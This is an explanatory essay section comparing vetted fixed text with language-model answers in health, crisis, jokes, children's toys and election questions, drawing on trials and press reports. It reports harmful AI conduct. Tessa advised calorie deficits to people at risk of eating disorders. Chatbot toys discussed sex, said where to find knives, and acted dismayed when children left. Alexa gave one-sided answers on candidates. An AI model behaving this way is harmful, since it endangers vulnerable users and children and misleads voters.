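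The most direct comparison with vetted text concerns the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine, or who were unsure. One group read their own government's material for at least three minutes. Two others spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed to encourage vaccination. The chatbot wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and kept to three sentences at a time for the other. A fourth group received neither the material nor a chatbot conversation.

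Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate within a year, from 0 to 100. Sehgal and colleagues report the differences from the fourth group as effect sizes, which divide a difference by the typical spread of the scores. Immediately afterwards, the effect was 0.53 for the government text, 0.48 for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the brief one. After 45 days, only the government text still had a measurable effect (0.17). None of the three led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated.

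The chatbot could answer each parent's particular worry, but this gave it no advantage. Parents typed only about 63 words on average, which may have given it little to work with. The usual chatbot wrote 821 words, more than the government leaflets contained. More parents also dropped out partway through in the chatbot groups. However, the experiment required everyone to spend three minutes on the material. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would choose to spend that long on a government web page. The trial also measured persuasion, so it can't show which source made more medical errors.

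Other trials favour generation. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American experiment in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, though the parents spent much longer with the chatbot and reported their intentions in the same sitting. In a Chinese trial, parents who could consult a chatbot for two weeks were much more likely to book or obtain the vaccine than parents who were offered nothing. The Chinese trial is stronger evidence that a chatbot can help, because its results include actual vaccinations, but a good leaflet might also have worked.

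*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offers evidence for combining vetted and generated content. Researchers offered 5,960 American adults a conversation in the Google Health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others got one of two agents that followed a predefined series of preparation steps. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better fitted to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and wanted to use the tool again. People designed the steps and the model supplied the words, which seems a sensible way to divide the work. But no group received vetted text alone, so the study can't show whether a good printed checklist would have done as well.

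### The case for letting a model answer

The case for generated answers is strongest when a person's question depends on their own circumstances and they have no doctor to ask. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* that China has 2.77 general practitioners per 10,000 people and Eastern Africa has 0.9, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe. They built a chatbot with patients and health workers, and in their trial of 2,113 people across 11 Chinese provinces, 59% lived in rural areas and just over half needed help with more than one kind of medical problem. An NHS-style page covers one condition, so a person with diabetes, a bad back and a new rash would have to combine three pages and work out for themselves whether the advice conflicted.

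Participants rated the chatbot as more useful than their usual primary care for understanding their health. Those who first watched short lessons on how to talk to it understood what care they needed better than those who didn't. Both groups used the chatbot because there were too few doctors for a comparison with ordinary care. The trial therefore shows that such a service can reach people and that they like it, but it can't show that the service made them healthier.

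Li and colleagues report that all of the chatbot's responses were safe, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella flagged at least a fifth of conversations as high-risk. The Chinese chatbot's careful consultation procedure may explain some of the gap, but differences in the researchers' standards very probably explain much of it. A team needs to decide what counts as unsafe before it uses any percentage to judge whether a model is safe enough.

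A model can also explain the same point in simpler words or in another language. Reading the American HPV leaflet required a ninth-grade reading level. A health service could commission an easier version and have clinicians check it in twenty languages, but they would have to recheck every version whenever the advice changed. Generated answers may be worse in less common languages, but someone who can't read the official leaflet may otherwise have no information.

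Personal details are the hardest thing to account for in fixed text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored 5,657 of the conversations after giving the judge a summary of what the user had already told ChatGPT. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to a user who had had surgery on the small intestine. Fitness advice went from one of the safest categories to one of the riskiest.

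This is a serious criticism of ChatGPT, which often had the information and did not act on it, but the problem is more basic for a vetted page, which is always written without that information. In a leaflet on exercise, the same user would have found advice to lift weights, with at best a line near the end about consulting a doctor after an operation. A page can cover exceptions its author foresees, but each one makes it longer, and on a smart speaker the listener has to sit through all of them.

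Vetted text can include questions, however. In a decision tree, clinicians write both the questions and the advice at the end of each path, so a parent can enter a baby's age before getting any advice about fever. But someone has to foresee every branch. The safety evidence for such tools is also thin. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, all of tools that followed fixed rules. In the largest study, of the Dutch app "Should I see a doctor?", researchers recruited 4,456 people but could assess safety for only 126.

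Some services now offer both vetted and generated answers. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker that let users choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. Because users chose, any difference between the two groups may reflect who they were and how ill they felt. Researchers could learn much more from the same number of sessions by assigning users at random.

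### Tessa

Switching from vetted to generated answers can also go wrong without a service's owner noticing. Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, designed it to deliver a short scripted course on body image. In a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, those who used the course became slightly less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

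In spring 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its telephone helpline, which made Tessa much more prominent. At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It told her she could safely lose one to two pounds a week, and recommended a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and weighing herself regularly. NEDA took Tessa down almost at once.

Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative features in 2022, and the advice most probably came from those features. Cass said its contract allowed the upgrade. NEDA said it had not been told about the change and would not have approved it. NEDA had in effect approved a supplier, as Amazon did when it certified skills, and the supplier then changed the product. The trial was no longer much evidence of what users would hear, because the women in it had used the scripts.

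Doctors give much the same advice to patients who need to lose weight, and a reviewer checking a general health website would probably have passed it. It was dangerous because the people reading it were likely to be at risk of an eating disorder. A list of vetted diet tips could have caused the same harm on that page. Fitzsimmons-Craft's scripts were safer mainly because their authors had written every line for these readers.

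A current model told that it was speaking to such people would be much less likely to recommend counting calories. But the problem has not gone away, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that ChatGPT had praised a dangerously low-calorie diet as "balanced".

### Fixed messages in a crisis

When a user mentions suicide, many chatbots combine generated and vetted text. The model keeps writing its own replies, and the software adds a fixed message with helpline details. This message is well suited to vetting because it is short, seldom changes and works for nearly everyone in one country, but it can help only if the software displays it.

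ChatGPT Health's crisis message was a banner headed "Help is available", with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only four of the descriptions, and it appeared in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

The banner appeared in a pattern that made little clinical sense. One patient, aged 27, said he had "thought about taking a lot of pills". The banner appeared all 16 times when he gave only his symptoms, and never when the researchers added normal blood test results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had, although having a method in mind is a sign of greater danger. Perhaps the test results led whatever software controlled the banner to classify the message as an ordinary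 medical query.

Even without the banner, ChatGPT told the 27-year-old to see a doctor within a day or two, which the physicians had judged acceptable. The researchers also required it to choose one of four levels of urgency, which a distressed person would not normally do. They tested the product soon after launch, so OpenAI may since have improved it. Still, users and regulators cannot rely on a banner that depends on whether a blood test is present.

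Checking the helpline message therefore leaves the harder problem of recognising a crisis, which is a routing decision. A team can rely less on that decision by keeping the helpline link on the screen throughout any conversation about mental health. A smart speaker would have to interrupt the conversation to mention the helpline. This is more intrusive, but losing a few seconds to an unnecessary interruption is much less serious than missing a crisis, which may result in a death.

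Some American states now require companies that run AI companions to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Since November 2025, New York has required these companies to have a procedure for detecting such thoughts and making the referral. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires them to have and publish a procedure for making referrals and for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content. The California law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, but exempts voice assistants on smart speakers if they do not sustain a relationship with the user.

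Neither state sets a minimum for how often the referral must appear when it should. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many referrals they made in the previous year. That number will include the times the banner appeared for the 27-year-old with the pills, but not the times it didn't appear because of his blood tests.

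## What works for jokes, games and challenges?

Jokes, games and challenges are easier to prepare than medical answers, because a good one suits almost anybody who asks. But a bad joke may offend someone, and a bad challenge can cause an injury. A bad game usually just bores a child, although a toy that chats freely can also bring up sex or violence. The main argument for using a language model for all three is that people tire of hearing the same thing, and a model can always write something new.

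### Does a model tell more jokes than a list?

In early 2023 that argument failed for jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,000 times, each in a new conversation, using ten different wordings. They got 1,008 jokes, and 917 of them were versions of the same 25, all of which were already on the internet. Four jokes made up about half the total, including the scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field" and the atoms that scientists don't trust because they make up everything. ChatGPT sometimes altered a joke so that it no longer made sense. For example, it produced a man who put his money in the blender to make time fly, as well as the jokes about a man who puts his money in the freezer to get cold hard cash and a man who puts his watch in the blender to make time fly.

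A list of 500 jokes would have been far more varied. By Jentzsch and Kersting's counts, any two requests had about a 7% chance of getting the same joke, counting only the five most common. With a random draw from 500 jokes, the chance would be 0.2%.

Models were still repetitive two years later. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers from each of 20 models to requests that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same company. Eight of the researchers also wrote answers, which were more varied than those of most models even though all eight worked or studied at the same institution.

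These models are now obsolete, but the repetition continued in later ones, at least for a while. *Persona Generators* (2026) found that jokes from ordinary prompts still clustered around skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. People also converge on the same jokes. When a cartoon caption contest showed a cross between a car and a wolf, 1,096 entrants, or 17%, made a joke about a hybrid.

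Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the repetition partly to the people who rate answers when a company trains a chatbot. They suggest that raters favour familiar text, so that the reward for an answer y is

reward = true quality + α × log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability the model gave that answer before this training. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of general answers that raters had judged equally correct, and got 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Training pushes the reward up, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Among jokes of equal quality, the chance of telling each one then becomes proportional to

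π(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and common jokes become even more likely relative to rare ones. Suppose one joke starts out twice as likely as another. With α at 0.57 and β at, say, 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the first joke ends up about 100 times as likely as the second.

A model can still produce rarer jokes if the request is worded differently. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for a coffee joke five times, they got the same pun about a mugging each time. When they asked for five jokes with a probability for each, they got five different jokes, including "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself." Across creative writing, this method raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, with larger gains for more capable models. The forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes a similar result. Models from OpenAI,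 Anthropic and Google all began with the joke about atoms, but when the writer asked each for five more, only one joke appeared twice.

Researchers also disagree about how similar models' answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a paper that described a severe lack of variety. They found that much of the similarity came from comparing answers to the same prompt, though some remained after they allowed for this. They don't settle the question, but they too found that better prompting reliably increased variety.

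A model can therefore offer more jokes than a list, but only if the team does more than pass on "tell me a joke". The team could also change the model's training, though this may lower the jokes' quality. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten jokes from a conventionally trained model, four of them about a chicken going to a séance "to get to the other side". An alternative training method gave a more varied set, but one item, in which the chicken went "to get to the ouff-side", isn't a joke.

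A curated list also has to avoid repeats, because listeners mind hearing the same joke twice, even if they don't mind that strangers have heard it. If the software draws at random from 500 jokes, a listener will more likely than not hear a repeat within the first 27. If it shuffles the list and tracks each household's place in it, the jokes last more than 16 months at one a day.

### Finding the funny ones

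Variety is of little use if the jokes are poor. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?* describes a comparison of internet memes made by people, by AI, and by the two together. The AI memes scored highest on average, but people made the funniest individual ones. eWeek's *Who is Funnier, Humans or AI?* gives a plausible reason: AI picks up patterns with broad appeal, while people draw on their own experience and occasionally produce something exceptional. Someone filling a list of 500 jokes can keep only the exceptional ones, but a model that answers live has to tell whatever it has just written, unless it writes several jokes and picks one.

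People often write unfunny jokes too. *Jokes Aside* (2026) describes a 2013 experiment with jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z". Raters found only 33% of the jokes written by people funny, compared with 16.3% of those written by a program. A good joke book is funnier mainly because someone has left out the jokes that don't work.

Picking good jokes is hard because people disagree so much about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines, and all three chose the same joke in 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. One editor's taste is therefore a poor guide to what millions of listeners will enjoy, although an editor can still recognise a joke that is cruel or makes no sense.

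Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that choosing a joke is now often harder than writing one. They entered a contest for jokes that had to include certain words or refer to a given headline. Three models supplied 50 candidates for each task, and software trained on people's preferences selected the winner. The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. On a collection of one-line jokes, the software correctly predicted people's choices 77% of the time. When they trained it on Reddit votes instead, its accuracy on the same collection was 51%, about as good as guessing, so a team would need to collect preferences from its own users. A more elaborate process doesn't necessarily produce better jokes. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes another entry, gave models extra tools for checking their work and judged the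 jokes no better than those from a simpler process.

A fixed list makes such preferences easy to collect. A popular assistant repeats each joke so often that its owner can quickly learn which ones lead people to ask for another, whereas a joke written for one listener gets only one reaction.

Using a model as the final judge is riskier. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared ratings from models and people for oogiri, a Japanese game of comic replies, and found only weak agreement. The models gave good marks even to replies unrelated to the prompt. Models may still be useful for catching offensive jokes, which is a different task from recognising funny ones.

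A model has a clear advantage when someone wants a joke about a particular subject. A list of 500 jokes won't have one about a friend's new tractor or this morning's headline. Jentzsch and Kersting found that the jokes ChatGPT wrote on request often lacked a comic element, as in one about a cat that raises its paw to catch a snowflake, but the contest entries show that teams have moved well beyond a single attempt. But people can also ask for jokes about a disabled classmate or a recent disaster. Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that humour easily becomes offensive and recommend explicit safety filters. When someone asks for a joke on no particular subject, a checked list avoids that problem and doesn't require a model to write a good one on the spot.

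### Toys that chat freely

Open conversation with children has caused much more serious problems. In 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, included AI chatbot toys for the first time in *Trouble in Toyland*, its yearly report on unsafe toys. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the group tested four: Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket; FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear; and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. The companies market them for children aged 3 to 12. Some toys talked in depth about sex, offered advice on where to find matches or knives, and acted dismayed when the tester wanted to leave.

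PIRG found that toy makers had added safeguards that adult chatbots lack, but that these varied in quality and sometimes broke down completely. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not raised, according to a PIRG passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, has an objection that better filters would not address. Its programme director, Rachel Franz, told NPR that such toys create "false trust and friendship" and take time from play with other people, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

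PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. The two that did especially badly were the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Both discussed sex in explicit detail and said where to find hazardous items in the home. The $120 panda gave "a detailed 10-point list" of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

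That decline matters for testing as well as for children. A chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, so it may refuse a question at the start and answer it half an hour later. A team could test millions of single answers and miss the problem. A fixed list does not have this problem, because the fortieth item in an afternoon comes from the same list as the first.

The researchers were looking for failures and sometimes had to prompt the toys for a long time, so their results don't show how often a child would hear such things. The same caution applies to Common Sense Media's assessment in January 2026. Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that the group judged more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children, including some about drugs and risky activities. Carley also reports that a toy yeti made by Ebloma directed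 young children to batteries and plastic bags. But children may well raise dangerous subjects in ordinary use, such as by asking a panda how to light a match after learning about camping.

NBC News tested three more toys in November 2026, and TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) describes the results. Contixo's Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, described historical atrocities in graphic detail when asked. Smile's Leizi AI Companion kept switching from English to Mandarin for no apparent reason. Fitkol's B.B. Hue, a rabbit sold as an educational tool, misspelled "apple" and "playground". The spelling mistakes would have been the easiest to avoid, because the rabbit's maker could have stored the correct spelling of every word a young child is likely to need.

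### Amazon's new rule

At the start of December 2026, Amazon removed most AI toys for children from its store. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) includes Fairplay's list of the affected brands: Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. AI companions for adults stayed on sale. The removals followed PIRG's report, NBC's tests and a letter from more than 150 organisations and experts.

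Brands now need Amazon's approval before they can list an AI toy. TechSpot reports that a toy must comply with privacy and design laws and have content filtering, parental controls, and a way for parents to review and delete their child's data. Amazon applies the same level of screening to fire extinguishers and life jackets. These rules are sensible, but most of them require features, and the panda had filters too. Amazon's certification of children's skills showed that a promise of good content is worth little unless somebody checks it thoroughly. Franz told Newsweek it was still unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future.

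She also said that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks", though Giella's article doesn't name them. *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up* (Hale, 2026) also reports finding toys with children's labels in the store's search results after the rule. A label doesn't prove that a toy contains an open chatbot, so it is hard to say how many got through.

Smile said it had voluntarily withdrawn some toys because of "inconsistent conversational responses and unintended language switching". Contixo and Fitkol did not reply to requests for comment. Miko told Newsweek that its robot does better than leading general-purpose models in the company's own child-safety tests, and that PIRG's 2026 report had named it as having the most consistent safeguards. PIRG did find that the Miko 3 had improved, since it protested less when researchers ended a conversation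 and parents could turn its chatbot off completely. Amazon still removed Miko along with the brands that had done far worse. That is unfair to Miko if its claims are right, but understandable while Amazon has no reliable way to tell good toys from bad.

California has gone further with a four-year ban, from January 2027, on making and selling certain AI companion toys for children under 16. New York has also imposed a five-year ban, from February 2027, on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. A toy that only plays recorded stories and quizzes would presumably fall outside both laws, so makers may soon have a commercial reason to use vetted content.

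### Games and stories with limits

A toy can offer more than a handful of recordings without using open chat. A model can write material for people to check in advance, as with the trivia in Explore with Alexa. Checking a large collection is realistic: at one minute per item, one person could read 30,000 items in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Amazon's mixture of human and AI review may have been cheaper, but a team that wants to know exactly what children will hear has to pay people to read every item.

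Stories can work the same way. Suppose a child makes five choices during an adventure, with three options each time. If every option has its own continuation, the writer needs 364 passages, including the opening, which an editor can read in a day or two. If the branches rejoin after each choice, the writer needs only 16 passages, and the child can still take 243 different routes. The drawback is that many of the choices won't matter much, and a sharp ten-year-old will soon notice.

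Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, chose a looser design. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters and offered them Stories, in which the user picks the characters and a genre, then guides the plot by making choices. The model still writes the text, so nobody has checked it, but a teenager choosing between plot options has less opportunity to steer the model toward dangerous content than one who can type anything for hours.

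There is much less evidence on how much children like these designs than on how open chat fails. Even good usage figures for Stories would be hard to interpret, because Character.AI withdrew open chat from the same users at the same time. A fairer test would offer children both a guided story and a well-protected chatbot, and record which they went back to a month later. Open chat might win easily, because a child who wants the dragon to open a bakery will be disappointed if the only options are to fight it or run away.

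Some games can combine a model with a fixed list. In a quiz, people can write the questions and approve the answers, while the model decides whether "a motor car" is close enough to "a car". If it gets this wrong, the child loses a point. Twenty Questions is harder to script because the player can ask anything about the hidden object, but the team can still choose the objects and limit the model's replies to "yes", "no" and "sometimes". Improvised make-believe is the hardest to limit in these ways, and it is also where a model is most useful.

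### What a safe challenge needs

The safety of a physical challenge depends on the setting as much as the wording. A current model would very probably refuse to suggest the penny stunt, and it could adapt an activity for a child in a wheelchair or for three brothers in the back of a car. But on a smart speaker without a camera, it can't see whether a child told to "spin round ten times" is on a lawn or at the top of the stairs, where spinning would be dangerous.

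A reviewer should therefore imagine the worst ordinary room, with stairs, a hot oven and a baby on the floor, and approve only what would be safe there. This rules out running, climbing, throwing, moving with closed eyes, and fetching things from another room. Here are some drafts that a well-meaning writer might submit:

| Draft | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Hold your breath for as long as you can. | The child may faint. | Hum one note while I count to five. |
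| Run and find something red. | The child may fall, or come back with a knife that has a red handle. | Stay where you are and spot five red things. |
| See how many grapes fit in your mouth. | The child may choke. | Name as many fruits as you can in thirty seconds. |
| Jump over the nearest thing you can see. | The nearest thing may be a glass table or a baby. | Sit down and make yourself as small as you can, then as tall as you can. |

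Each item also needs an age range, and the lower end matters most because younger siblings join in. If the assistant doesn't know who is listening, it should offer only challenges that suit the youngest child likely to copy them.

Games and challenges are best when they need no equipment. When an item does need something, the reviewer should consider what a child might use instead. A writer who asks for a soft ball may be thinking of a rolled-up sock, but the child may only have a cricket ball. A challenge for a child who may be alone should not involve food, batteries, plastic bags, cords, water, heat or anything electrical.

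Supervision is the hardest condition to enforce, because an assistant can ask whether an adult is present but can't confirm the answer, and a child who wants to play will say yes. Activities that need an adult belong in a separate list that a parent opens on a phone, with the full instructions on the screen. The livelier exercises could go there too, because the safe versions in the table are rather tame and a ten-year-old who has been indoors for a week probably wants to jump about. Livdahl's daughter could safely do vigorous exercises from a PE teacher's video partly because her mother was in the room.

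The wording has to be safe even if the child hears only half of it. Alexa read the penny stunt and stopped before the warning, and a child may stop listening just as early. Any limit should come before the action, as in "Five times only, stretch up to the ceiling". Each challenge also needs a definite end, because "as many as you can" encourages a competitive child to continue until something goes wrong. A PE teacher and someone trained in first aid could review the list together, then watch a few children try each item, since children misunderstand instructions in ways that adults don't foresee.

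Once every item meets these conditions, a model can safely help choose among them. If it gives a restless child a quiet challenge, the child can ask for another. But the assistant should read out the approved words exactly, because a model that changes "five times" to "as many times as you can" removes the limit the reviewer set.

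## What do vetted lists cost in coverage, freshness and satisfaction?

A team that checks every challenge carefully can approve only a limited number. The list will have nothing for some requests, some of its answers will go out of date, and some users would have preferred a conversation.

### A few common requests and many rare ones

Like ALICE's users, people who search Google ask for a few things very often and most things rarely. SparkToro's *New Research* (2024) covers 332 million Google searches from about 130,000 American devices over 21 months. The 148 most common search terms made up almost 15% of the searches, and the top 10,000 made up 46%. Those shares exclude terms with fewer than 100 searches. Including them would raise the average from about 121 searches per person each month to about 200, so the top 10,000 terms would account for closer to 28% of all searches.

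An invented example shows what this does to a vetted list. Suppose a first-aid feature gets 100,000 requests a day, spread over 5,000 different questions, and the frequency of each question is inversely proportional to its rank. If the team answers the n most common questions, its coverage is

C(n) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/5,000) ≈ (ln n + 0.58) / 9.09

| Answers on the list | Coverage | Requests a day for the last answer added |
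|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 1,100 |
| 100 | 57% | 110 |
| 500 | 75% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 11 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 2 |

Each doubling of the list adds about 7.6 percentage points. If a clinician needs two hours to write and check an answer, going from 100 answers to 200 takes 200 hours, while going from 2,500 to 5,000 takes 5,000 hours for the same gain.

Real requests may be less concentrated than this. If SparkToro's 320,775 terms had followed the same rule, the top 148 would have made up about 42% of searches instead of 15%. Part of the gap arises because SparkToro counted each wording separately, and several wordings can express one intent. But even a slightly flatter curve, with frequency falling with the 0.8 power of rank, would mean that 100 answers covered only about 35% of requests in the first-aid example. A team therefore needs to plot its own logs before deciding that a list is feasible.

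A vetted list will miss some questions however long the team works on it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that 25% of Google searches in 2007 were ones Google had never seen before, and that the figure has been 15% since 2013. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller was surprised it had stayed at about 15% despite AI search. In SparkToro's data for September 2024, terms that appeared only once made up 59% of the terms but 2.2% of the searches. SparkToro attributes the difference to many new searches being about something that has just happened, such as an album release, so that many people make them at once. Google may also be counting distinct wordings, which would give a higher share.

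People often make a familiar request in new words, so neither figure measures the share of requests that a vetted list would miss. Google may never have received the query "my toddler has eaten half a purple crayon", but a vetted answer about swallowed crayons would cover it.

This problem mostly doesn't affect requests for jokes, quiz questions and challenges, because the same item can suit nearly everyone of the right age. A medical question needs its own answer, since even a perfect page about burns doesn't help someone with a nosebleed.

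Menus can make a short list feel more complete. *A Chatbot to Meet Parents’ Information Needs* describes a scripted chatbot for parents whose newborn screened positive for sickle cell trait. Parents liked choosing from a menu, and some didn't know what to ask without one. But *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* cites tests of similar scripted tools in which people needed to ask their own questions, and proposes letting a language model handle those. A menu also hides gaps in the list, because people can't choose a question that isn't there. Even a team that never plans to generate answers should let users type questions, if only to learn what the list is missing.

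### Keeping answers up to date

Every item on a vetted list needs a named owner responsible for keeping it correct and a date for the owner to review it. An expiry date is stricter than a review date because the software stops using the item if nobody has renewed it by then. The user then gets the fallback instead of an answer that may be wrong. Drug doses need earlier expiry dates than jokes, which can safely go years without expiring.

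Suppose 4% of a list's medical answers become wrong each year, at random times. With a yearly review, a wrong answer stays in use for six months on average, so about 2% of the list is wrong at any moment, or ten answers out of 500. Reviewing twice a year halves that number but doubles the work. If each answer takes half an hour to review, two reviews a year take 500 hours for a list of 500 answers and 5,000 hours for a list of 5,000, which is enough work for about three full-time clinicians. By comparison, rereading 500 jokes once a year takes about eight hours.

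The rare answers at the end of a long medical list take as much work to maintain as the common ones, although hardly anyone receives them. A team can save some of this work by leaving out details that change often. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, a paper on a chatbot for people recovering from addiction, gives the example of contact details for a patient's care team. These would need regular updating to be of much use, and patients may already have them on their phones. It also helps to divide the work, as with the sickle cell chatbot, where each American state's screening team can edit the text about its own programme.

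Scheduled reviews are too slow for sudden changes, such as a drug recall or the CDC's rewrite of its page on vaccines and autism, so the owner also needs a list of events that require an immediate check.

### Alexa and the 2024 election

On 21 July 2024, for example, Joe Biden withdrew from the American presidential race and Kamala Harris entered it. On 3 September a video went viral of a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it couldn't promote a particular party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Harris, it called her "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". KGW, an American television station, published a fact-check that repeated the test on several Echo devices and confirmed the difference.

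Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gives the fullest explanation of these responses. Amazon's information team had written manual overrides, which are fixed replies that replace Alexa's usual answers to certain requests. The team had written overrides for requests for reasons to vote for Trump or Biden, but not for Harris, because so few people had asked about her, so Alexa generated an answer. Between 21 July and 2 September, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times, or about five times a day.

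This account comes from a single unnamed person familiar with a briefing that Amazon gave to congressional staff. The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) supports part of it, citing internal Amazon documents. According to the Post, the problem came from Info LLM, software added to Alexa in late 2023 to improve its accuracy, and employees manually blocked the questions after the video appeared. The Post does not report that overrides already existed for Trump and Biden. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* describes tests in which Alexa gave two differently worded refusals to the Trump question. Amazon may have stored several refusals, or a model may have written them. The missing override is the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain.

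If this account is correct, Amazon wrote overrides for the most popular requests first, much as ALICE's developers had written replies. Starting with popular requests is a good way to increase coverage, but it fails when several answers need to be consistent with one another. Alexa's refusal to promote Trump looked biased only because Alexa would promote Harris, even though few people had asked about her. Amazon could have avoided the problem by writing a single rule covering all candidates, or by requiring someone to check every override that mentioned Biden on the day he withdrew.

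The existing overrides were also too narrow. The Post reports that Alexa gave reasons not to vote for Trump until an employee blocked that answer too. While looking for the cause, another employee found that Alexa still named as a candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had dropped out in August. That error came from outdated information, not from Info LLM.

Hand-written replies made the repair quick. According to Fox Business, Amazon learned of the problem within an hour after the video appeared and added an override for Harris within two. It later audited the system and wrote overrides for all candidates and several other election questions. Removing the language model might have made Alexa less accurate, because Amazon had at first seen fewer errors on political questions after adding it. In October 2023, Alexa had repeatedly told users that the 2020 election was "stolen".

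### Do people prefer generated replies?

Until recently, nearly all mental health chatbots were scripted. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) cites a review in which 92.5% of the chatbots relied entirely on decision trees. Studies have found that scripted chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, but that people find them repetitive, predictable and bad at handling anything complicated.

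Woebot Health, which made one of the best-known of these chatbots, compared a scripted version with a partly generated one in October 2023. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports that 160 American adults each used one version for two weeks, with 81 randomly assigned to the generative version. Both versions used the same exercises, such as finding a more balanced way to think about a worry.

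| Measure | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems it understood correctly, according to the user | 69% | 98% |
| Sessions per person | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Days of use | 9 | 10 |

The generative version was much better at understanding what people told it, but its users were no more satisfied than those with the scripted version. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference in satisfaction, and scores varied so much between people that the true gap could easily be a point or two in either direction. Only 34% of the scripted group correctly identified which version they had, compared with 66% of the generative group, so the scripts were evidently less obvious than one might expect.

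Campellone and colleagues also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. Four were undesirable in other ways. Three were in Spanish, after a user had written in Spanish, and one told a person with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". By the rule of three, finding no such failures in 2,207 replies is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 740, but the rule assumes independent tests, and these replies came from too few people to count as independent.

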